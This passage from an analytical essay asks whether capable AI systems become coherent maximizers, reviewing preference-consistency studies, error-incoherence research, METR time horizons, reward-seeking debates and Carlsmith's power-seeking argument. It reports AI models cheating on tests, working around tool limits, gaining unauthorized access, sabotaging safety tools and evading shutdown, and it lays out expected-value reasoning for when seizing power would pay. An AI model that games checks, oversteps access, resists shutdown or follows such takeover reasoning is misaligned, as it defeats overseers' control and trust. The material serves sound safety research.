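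This supports a weak version of premise 2, namely that more capable models' answers fit a utility function better when the form of the question stays the same. But the method could not detect the preferential gaps that Thornley thinks a capable agent might have. When a model always picked "A" whichever outcome came first, Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two orders and recorded a 50–50 split, which they interpreted as indifference. A model with a preferential gap could produce the same split. Telling the two apart would require improving one outcome slightly and checking whether the model then prefers it.

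One of their other findings counts against consistency over time. GPT-4o's choices between 1,000 dollars now and a larger sum later closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve, and the fit is better in larger models. Suppose a model divides each sum by 1 plus 0.1 for every month of delay. It prefers 1,000 dollars now to 1,500 dollars in a year, which it values at 682. If it is offered the same choice five years in advance, it values the sums at 143 and 183, so it prefers the larger one. Once the five years have passed, its preference will switch to the smaller sum. Mazeika and colleagues always compared a later sum with money now, so they did not test whether models reverse their choices in this way.

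### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected their results. They asked the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. Critics have since changed the content of the questions or the options, and this has had larger effects.

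The most widely discussed result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life, was inferred from fitted curves, not from offering GPT-4o that trade. The researchers fitted a curve for each group, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, and calculated how many lives in each group had equal utility. Such ratios are sensitive to small errors. If two groups' curves have the same slope, halving the gap between them changes a ratio of 10 to about 3.

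When one critic repeated the comparison but had each option state who would die as well as who would be saved, GPT-4o's ratio fell from 5.9 to 1.4. One of the paper's authors replied that the new options described different states of the world, so their utilities need not match the old ones. The author agreed that the models do not contain a single utility function, and added that letting a model reason before it answered brought the ratios much closer to 1.

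Similar doubts apply to surveys of models' cultural values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that such evaluations are unreliable and that researchers often omit systematic robustness checks.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the consistency claim more directly. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and used a language model to write weaker and stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder from least to most desirable. After checking the ladders with people and a second model, they kept 100. They then had models choose between each step and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. Against the same statement, a model with consistent preferences should choose a step at least as often as the one below it. A model that chooses the fourth step 50% of the time and the fifth only 48% fails the test.

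Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these seven-step sequences passed. The models ranked pairs of steps from the same ladder correctly 97% of the time, so confusion about which step was better does not explain the failures. Larger models did not always do better. From smallest to largest, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41% without reasoning, and 58%, 74% and 59% with it. The smallest model with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it.

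This test can be too strict. If a model's true chance of choosing one step is 50% and its chance of choosing the next is 55%, 20 trials of each will show a fall about a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this noise by using the setting that makes a model's answers least random. The test can also be too lenient, since a model that gives the same answer at all seven steps passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its average choices barely changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top. The models did better on a gentler measure, with the closest curve without reversals accounting for an average of 93% of the variation in their choices.

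Ajayi's results are compatible with a utility function that predicts most of a model's choices, but they undermine the idea that a function fitted to some choices will reliably predict slightly different ones. Consistency also varied widely by subject. For models with reasoning, 89% of the sequences about life and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data.

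### One ordering or several

Mazeika's statistical model treats inconsistency as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such noise can explain the inconsistency. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it will choose A over C at least 70% of the time. They put four sets of questions to seven open-weight models, asking which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

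The models broke the rule far more often than noise would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave as if it first picks one of several consistent rankings and then answers according to it. If the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B were equally likely, the model would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The directors' votes in Bales's company formed the same kind of cycle. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to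 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.6 for answers pooled from many people.

Some of these rankings may be different ways of guessing rather than rival sets of values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took nearly five rankings, even though every question has a correct answer. Some current models are evidently much closer to having a single ranking than others. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking with noise was the best description on three of the four sets of questions.

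In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked how much that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers 300 dollars for one flight and 380 for another. If the flights cost 250 and 300, the user gains 50 dollars from the first and 80 from the second, so the second could cost 30 dollars more before the user became indifferent between them. When the researchers asked a model for such differences directly, its answers often disagreed with the amounts it had given for each option separately, and no single utility function measured in dollars could reproduce both. This matters for building shopping assistants, but it is weaker evidence about premise 2 because the models were estimating someone else's preferences.

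None of these experiments offered a model a series of trades to see whether it would end up with a sure loss, so they don't test the link in premise 2 between avoiding dominated strategies and having a utility function. They do show that models which are already useful, and in some cases very capable, have preferences that only approximately fit a utility function.

### Errors on repeated attempts

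In 2023 the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. This differs from the usual picture of a misaligned AI as a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. One critic thinks the questions mixed up different ideas. A thermostat is easier than Google to describe as pursuing one fixed goal, but that may only mean that Google has more complicated goals.

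Sohl-Dickstein then worked with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), whose paper is called *The Hot Mess of AI*, to measure something similar in models. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance comes from differences between attempts. Suppose a model writes code that passes a test in 6 out of 10 attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.4. The average score of 0.6 falls short by 0.4, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16 and the remaining 0.24 is variance. The model's error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%. A model that failed the test every time would have an error-incoherence of 0%.

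The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. They answered multiple-choice questions on advanced science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and responded to questions such as whether they would accept being switched off. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on the probabilities the model gave each answer. Other versions gave similar results.

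The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. Another critic suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, in which case the result may reflect the questions more than the models. But asking a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

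Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

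Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model has a bias² of 0.06 and a variance of 0.04, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 40% to 14%. Averaging is harder with actions, since an agent that has deleted a file usually can't go back and try again.

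### What a rise in error-incoherence means

Error-incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise when a company replaces a model with a better one, even if both parts of the error fall.

| Model | Total error | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 40% |
| New | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 80% |

The new model's error-incoherence is twice as high, but its variance has fallen fivefold and its consistent error thirtyfold, so by any ordinary standard it behaves more consistently. In the coding example, error-incoherence for a single test always equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing 10% of the time to 90% also goes from 10% to 90% "incoherent".

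The original version of the paper called this measure simply "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that readers would take the word in its everyday sense. By this definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, and an AI system with very little bias and slightly more variance is highly incoherent even if it almost never makes a mistake. The critique also argued that the paper emphasized the few cases in which larger models became less consistent. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

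A commenter pointed out that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. An ideal rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves from game to game, and the measure would count this as inconsistency.

One of the researchers replied, agreeing with some of these points and acknowledging that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. The researcher also named two kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The team then changed the term to "error-incoherence". In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They add that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, so it reveals little about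 open-ended or hidden goals.

They still regard the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. One commenter supported this view by arguing that a model with great skill and the wrong goal should fail consistently, like the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. A model that picked a new goal at random each time would have trouble with long tasks, because its goal might change before it finished. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against a model having both strong skills and a fixed wrong goal. But even this commenter considered the evidence extremely weak.

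The commenter's reasoning is weak partly because bias does not have to come from a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times may simply have learned a common misconception. The critique similarly attributes the smaller imitation optimizers' bias to a lack of ability. A model with a hidden goal might also behave well during testing and make only ordinary, scattered mistakes. Its error-incoherence would then be high, and the commenter's reasoning would favor the wrong conclusion.

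Hägele and colleagues have a more general argument against premise 3. A language model moves from one state to the next as it produces text, and only a tiny fraction of all systems that move between states optimize a fixed objective. They infer that developers won't get an optimizer without considerable effort. The critique's objection is that only a tiny fraction of these systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do so very well because developers train them to. Developers are now making a considerable effort to train models that can reach difficult goals over long periods. The argument does show that goal-directedness needs an explanation, which training could provide.

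The paper is also less reassuring about premise 5 than its title suggests. The researchers believe the objectives in their tests closely matched what people wanted. They worry that when an objective doesn't match, other errors will shrink as models improve, leaving that mismatch as the main source of failure. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly chosen objectives.

### Staying on a task

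Long tasks give a more direct measure of whether a system can keep working towards a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks that use research and software engineering skills. It measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and had reached 14.5 hours by February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6.

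The time horizon for an 80% success rate was much shorter, at about an hour. If Opus 4.6 had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, the 80% figure would be 4.7 hours, about a third of the 50% figure. The larger difference suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model, and that it fails some fairly short tasks while completing others that take people days. A model that completes a long task has shown that it can keep working towards a result, but one that fails may have lacked some piece of knowledge rather than lost track of its aim.

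The most capable models have become difficult to measure. METR said in January 2026 that its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June, METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

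Longer time horizons are compatible with the hot mess paper's results, although one commenter found it ridiculous to suggest that models might be getting less coherent when the whole industry was working to extend those horizons. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each one. It finishes the task about 60% of the time. If a better model cuts the chance to 0.1%, it finishes about 95% of the time. The remaining failures may still happen at a different step on each attempt, so error-incoherence can stay high even as the model finishes far more often.

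The growth in time horizons is the strongest evidence here for part of premise 3. Capable models can work for many hours toward a specified result and adjust when something goes wrong. However, METR's tasks come with instructions and an end point, so, like Drexler's services, they don't require a goal that lasts beyond the task.

### From stated preferences to action

Premise 3 also claims that systems with coherent preferences will act to bring about what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues tested a simple version of this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is far better than a random choice from a long list, but the test measured only what the models said they would do.

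*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests models' behaviour as well as their answers to questions. The researchers first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. By the standards of *Utility Engineering*, these preferences were highly coherent. But when the researchers used the rankings in behavioural experiments, the preferences failed to work as incentives.

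This fits Shah's argument that a system can have a utility function without having goals. The same model may still work for hours when told to make a program pass its tests. Goal-directed behaviour in current models seems to come mainly from the assigned task and from training to complete such tasks, and much less from the preferences researchers find by asking models to choose between outcomes.

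## Learned behaviour: whether trained systems seek out extreme solutions

Today's models pursue the tasks people give them largely because developers trained them to. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that a capable system searches hard for whichever option scores highest, including options its designers never imagined. Whether real systems do this depends on what they learn in training.

### Planners and trained networks

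An idealized planner lists every plan open to it, predicts the results, scores each plan and carries out the highest-scoring one. If the scoring contains a mistake, the list also includes a plan that exploits it, and nothing in this procedure rules that plan out. A trained network uses a huge collection of numbers to turn what it observes into an action, without any such list. Training has adjusted those numbers to make rewarded actions more likely.

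Suppose a robot can either pick up a piece of litter or walk past. A number θ sets its probability of picking the litter up, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so p is 50% when θ is 0. Each time the robot picks up litter, a training rule adds the reward multiplied by (1 − p) to θ. If θ starts at 0 and the reward is 1 point, the first success raises θ to 0.5 and p to 62%, and the second raises θ to 0.88 and p to 71%. The reward appears only in the trainer's calculation. The robot doesn't have to know that rewards exist, and it will keep picking up litter after training stops.

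In 2022 Alex Turner argued that trained systems don't generally try to obtain reward, because reward only strengthens whatever computations came before it. Turner also thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a statement of what designers value, or to look for one that would be safe to maximize, because training won't produce a system that maximizes it.

Suppose a person rewards the robot by pressing a button. Turner doubts that even a clever robot would seize the button and press it forever, partly because nobody has ever rewarded it for pressing the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. The robot may also have come to care about clean streets. It could then foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to care about the button, and that the streets would stay dirty. People who have never taken cocaine can avoid it for a similar reason, even if they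 know how rewarding it would be.

### Agents that don't try to fool their own judgment

Turner illustrates a related argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about choosing plans that she would rate as hard work. At first he would study either way. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. A boy who wants high ratings will start spending time there. As he gets smarter, he will find larger flaws in her judgment, and eventually perhaps a speech so persuasive that she would give full marks to any plan containing it. A boy who cares about working hard would have no reason to give the speech, because it wouldn't get any work done.

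The hard-working boy also judges plans and can misjudge them, but he picks the best-looking of a few plans and doesn't search for ones he would overrate. Suppose all plans are equally good and his judgment has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, he would overrate the best-looking of three plans by about 0.85 and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. If his errors were heavy-tailed, he would overrate the best-looking of a million by far more.

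One critic objected that an AI that takes the best of all possible plans would beat one that doesn't, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. Turner replied that an exhaustive search wastes effort, because the agent must guard its judgment against the misleading plans its own search seeks out. An agent with limited time has to choose what to think about, and it would do better not to spend an hour composing an argument to deceive itself.

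Another critic imagined an agent that had learned to value diamonds and worthless look-alikes equally. It could fill the universe with look-alikes without fooling itself, because it would be getting what it wanted. Turner's argument therefore rules out one source of extreme solutions, the agent's search for errors in its own evaluation, but a system that has learned the wrong values can still pursue them too far.

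### Why training might still favour the score

Training keeps whatever scores well, which seems a reason to expect systems that aim at the score. Turner answers that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people want many things besides that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If a robot in a maze earns points only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then a robot that wants points, one that wants to reach the goal and one that likes red things will all score the same.

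This answer works less well when a model can earn reward without doing the intended task. Suppose two models each solve 60% of programming problems honestly, but one also cheats whenever it fails and the tests allow it. If a tenth of the problems it can't solve have tests that allow cheating, it passes 64% of the time. Training will favour the model that cheats, even if neither model has reward as a goal.

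Critics also note that Turner's original argument covered only methods that adjust behaviour directly, as in the litter example. People make important decisions by predicting consequences and comparing them, and several critics expect any highly capable AI to do the same. One says that reward is the target for both people and language models. Turner accepts that some theoretical designs would pursue reward, but does not think they resemble the systems developers train.

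However, Turner has changed his mind about one step in his argument, that a system would develop other values before it learned what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. He would concede that he was wrong if a system trained in the usual way tampered with its reward signal and, in more than 70% of varied cases, preferred a higher signal to finishing the task. He cites an Anthropic experiment that led a model from milder forms of gaming towards editing its own reward function. The model edited it in far fewer than 1% of trials.

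A model that keeps trying until something works can also exploit flaws in a measure without wanting a high score, especially on hard problems. Coding agents write a program, run the tests and revise the program until it passes. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of passing because the program is correct and a 1% chance of passing because of a flaw in the tests. If the agent stops at the first success, one in six of its finished programs will rely on the flaw. On a harder problem, where the chance of a correct program is only 0.1%, the share rises to 91%.

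### Language models with more than one target

A set point, where too much is as bad as too little, should give a system no reason to go to extremes. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect such targets. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks: harvesting a crop that regrows, keeping one quantity near a set point, keeping two quantities near their set points, and dividing a harvest between two goods with diminishing returns. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the history so far, including a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

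Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep one quantity near a target. When they had two quantities, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes drove one far beyond its target after a period of good behaviour. Consuming a unit earned 1 point, but at every step the model lost 10 points per unit of distance for any quantity more than 10 units from its target.

In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for seven steps, then began consuming too much of one resource. From step 31, its requests rose from 15 units to 20, 25, 30 and 35, and they kept rising, with a few interruptions, to 325 units at step 99. That last request earned 325 points, but the quantity was by then almost 11,000 units above its target, which reduced the score by about 110,000 points.

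The models also neglected one of the two goods in the harvest task. Claude 3.5 Haiku could divide 10 units between them at each step, and in one run it gave all 10 to the same good from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. The harvest earned about 254 points in total, but an equal final split would have earned 337. The task also penalized imbalance, and at the last step the model gained less than 1 point from harvesting and lost 460 to the penalty. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures.

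Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give overall failure rates because they wanted to classify the failures, not rank the models. Some runs went well throughout. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that once a model has switched to maximizing one objective, it usually does not recover. They consider these failures more worrying than ordinary confusion because they systematically resemble those of a runaway optimizer.

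The resemblance to maximizing may be superficial. The supply of resources in the set-point task was unlimited, so a model maximizing consumption could have requested a billion units at once. Requests that grow by 5 at a time look more like the continuation of a number series. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its recent actions instead of following its instructions. In the crop task, GPT-4o mini repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units even when the crop was at its maximum, which is consistent with copying but not with maximizing.

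They also suggest that training may add up the rewards for different objectives linearly, which would make it acceptable to pursue one objective and neglect the others. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they say they are describing behaviour, not mechanisms.

The experiments were also limited to two small models, much weaker than those of late 2026. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may have encouraged the models to consume more, and the written rules for the harvest task didn't mention the penalty for imbalance, although the models could see it in their rewards. Even so, the results count against assuming that a model will stay within bounds because its objective sets them. A set point removes the incentive to overshoot, but a system that doesn't reliably follow its incentives can still overshoot.

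### Reward hacking in agents

Most of what researchers call reward hacking in language models is what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming. They compare it to a student copying homework to get the right answers. For example, a model might write a program that contains the expected answers to a set of tests instead of solving the general problem. Turner distinguishes specification gaming from tampering with the reward signal for its own sake, and argues that researchers have seen a great deal of gaming but very little tampering.

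Developers now test for such behaviour before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes it among the risks evaluated. The clearest sign of its scale comes from METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often on tasks METR had designed to measure ability that the result was almost useless.

A model may cheat or cause harm even if it understands how people would judge that behaviour. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests models on management decisions in which they choose between meeting an operational goal and avoiding harm. Many models chose the harmful option. When the researchers asked the same models to rate on a seven-point scale which option was worse, the models' answers broadly agreed with people's. They recognized the harm but gave the goal priority, which supports Yudkowsky's assumption that a capable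 system can know what its designers meant and still not act on it.

Models can also drift towards optimising a metric during use, without further training. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 research in which feedback led models to increase a metric such as social media engagement, but also made their content more toxic. This resembles the content feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

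### Effects on wider behaviour

Training that rewards a model for cheating on programming tests may change how it behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of an experimental model trained on real coding environments from the development of Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

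The survey on self-improvement describes a similar result with harmless tasks. After researchers trained models to do things like game a metric for judging poetry, the models expressed a desire for dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown.

These results are hard to explain as a search for the highest score, because helping a malicious actor doesn't raise a poem's score. It seems more likely that rewarding one kind of cheating strengthened a broader tendency to act like a system that cheats. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes a system's habits rather than simply giving it a goal. Turner also points out that when a model writes about wanting reward, it could be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. It could also value reward for its own sake, and we can't tell which from its written reasoning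 alone.

A model might become dangerous because training on a flawed measure gave it bad general tendencies, even if it never searched very hard for the top score on that measure. This would support the case for catastrophe in a different way from premises 4 and 5.

### Working around restrictions

Outside the laboratory, agents have more often persisted at a task than pursued an objective without limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

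Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will fetch, to block certain unwanted actions, and several models used link-shortening services to get around the limit. This is a small, real instance of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

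One of the most widely reported cases did not come from strong optimization of any objective. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which could have harmed an innocent person. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing the model making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

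More serious incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. In a great many of those transcripts, the model had no internet access and could not have caused such an incident, so dividing four by 481 million would understate the risk for models that do have access.

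Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a further review of recent tests, in which models used various mistakes in the setup of their isolated test environments without compromising any outside system. Together these reports show that capable agents often use openings their designers overlooked, but they don't show agents continuing to gather data or access after they had what the task required.

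### Exploiting a measure and going to an extreme

The argument for catastrophe combines exploiting a flawed measure with pushing something to an extreme, but systems often do one without the other. A system that pushes something to an extreme may not score well on any measure.

| Behaviour | High score? | Did what people wanted? | Extreme result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that contains the answers to its tests | Yes | No | No |
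| GPT-4o mini consuming 325 units in one step | No | No | Yes |
| A machine that floods a workshop to fill a cauldron | Yes | No | Yes |

Premise 5 is about cases like the flood, in which the extreme result itself earns the high score. The evidence from current models includes many cases like the program, some like the runaway consumption, and few like the flood.

This may be partly because many training measures have a ceiling. Once a program passes every test, more cheating can't raise its score. Advertising revenue has no obvious ceiling, so a system could keep increasing it by taking more extreme actions. Current agents also have limited power, and may settle for a simpler trick when they can't carry out an extreme one. The absence of extreme results so far is therefore better evidence about today's models and tasks than about what a much more capable system would do with an open-ended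 measure.

### Strong search with a reliable checker

In mathematics, a system can search very hard against a measure that is almost exactly right. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

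Finding a proof can take a great deal of optimization. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and at each step only one of 10 plausible moves works. A random sequence of moves would succeed one time in 10^1,000, so finding the proof takes about 3,300 bits of optimization. Choosing the best of 60,000 chatbot answers takes only about 16 bits. Real systems don't try moves at random, and much of the optimization comes from knowing which moves are promising. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point in July 2026 about an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

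A proof that passes Lean's check is correct however many failed attempts came before it, whereas an answer that scores well on a learned reward model deserves more suspicion after a long search. Capability can therefore involve very strong optimization, contrary to what the more optimistic critics of premise 4 claim, and the result can still be harmless if the measure matches the goal.

The match is imperfect because Lean checks the statement somebody typed, which may not be the one they meant. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgot to require positive numbers, a system could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. People can usually catch such mistakes by reading the statement, which is much shorter than the proof.

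Ordinary errors return when there is no formal check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of which included computer-checkable proof code. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a complete formal proof would expose.

Lean's measure also doesn't reward proofs for being short or easy to read. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than 200 times as long as a 76,000-line version posted five days later. This fits Russell's observation that a system may let variables outside its objective go to extremes, but an overlong proof does little harm beyond wasting readers' time.

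The actions a system takes during the search could matter much more. Lean checks only the finished proof, so an agent that broke into other people's computers to search faster would pass the same check as one that stayed within its budget.

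## Catastrophe without a maximizer

If a capable AI need not be a maximizer, we can't infer from its competence alone that it will push a flawed objective to an extreme. A catastrophe could still happen, but the argument for one would rest on narrower assumptions about how developers train AI systems, what jobs they give them, and how much control those systems have.

### Planning, awareness and a motive for power

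Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a detailed argument of this kind about systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to predict what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. Carlsmith does not assume that such a system maximizes expected utility, that its goals are simple or long-term, or that it plans in every situation. Shah's twitching robot doesn't plan, so it is not a counterexample to this argument.

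The argument has six premises. By 2070, developers will be able to build these systems, and they will have strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control, which will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

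The central idea is that power helps with almost any goal. In one experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, because controlling them made a team more likely to win.

Carlsmith separates power-seeking from other ways an AI can go wrong. Suppose a system that should supply electricity to two towns sends it only to the first during certain storms. People in the second town may suffer badly, but engineers can take the system offline. The problem is much worse if the system also breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or locks the engineers out. Systems that don't seek power can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they won't resist when people try to stop them.

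Developers might avoid the danger by training systems never to consider seizing power. Carlsmith thinks this could work but considers it delicate, because a system with a bad goal and a good model of the world would have to keep overlooking plans that serve the goal. The argument would also be much weaker if systems without these three properties could do the same work, as Drexler hoped, but the strong demand for agents makes that less likely.

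### Whether a modest goal gives a reason to seize power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or a stockpile of resources, because acquiring them would only delay the milk.

Whether it makes sense for an AI system to seize power depends heavily on its goal. Suppose a system is sent to buy milk, and a trip to the shop succeeds 99% of the time. Seizing power would guarantee the milk, but if the attempt failed, people would switch the system off. Even if the system doesn't mind the delay, seizing power makes sense only if it is more than 99% likely to work. Now suppose another system wants as much money as possible, and honest work would earn it a millionth of what it could get by controlling the world economy. An attempt to take control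 with a one-in-100,000 chance of success would then be worth ten times as much in expectation as honest work.

A goal can also be modest in quantity but take a long time to complete. If the first system has to deliver milk every morning for a century, and there is a 5% chance each year that people will switch it off, its chance of finishing is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success would then look attractive. This supports Drexler's emphasis on tasks that end.

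Carlsmith considers a related objection, that most people don't seem to seek much power. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people's restraint depends partly on their circumstances, and a far more capable system might find power just as easy to get. A satisficer that can already meet its standard doesn't need the extra power, but it has no reason to refuse it either, unless its standard also covers what it may do to people.

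### Whether power-seeking follows from having goals

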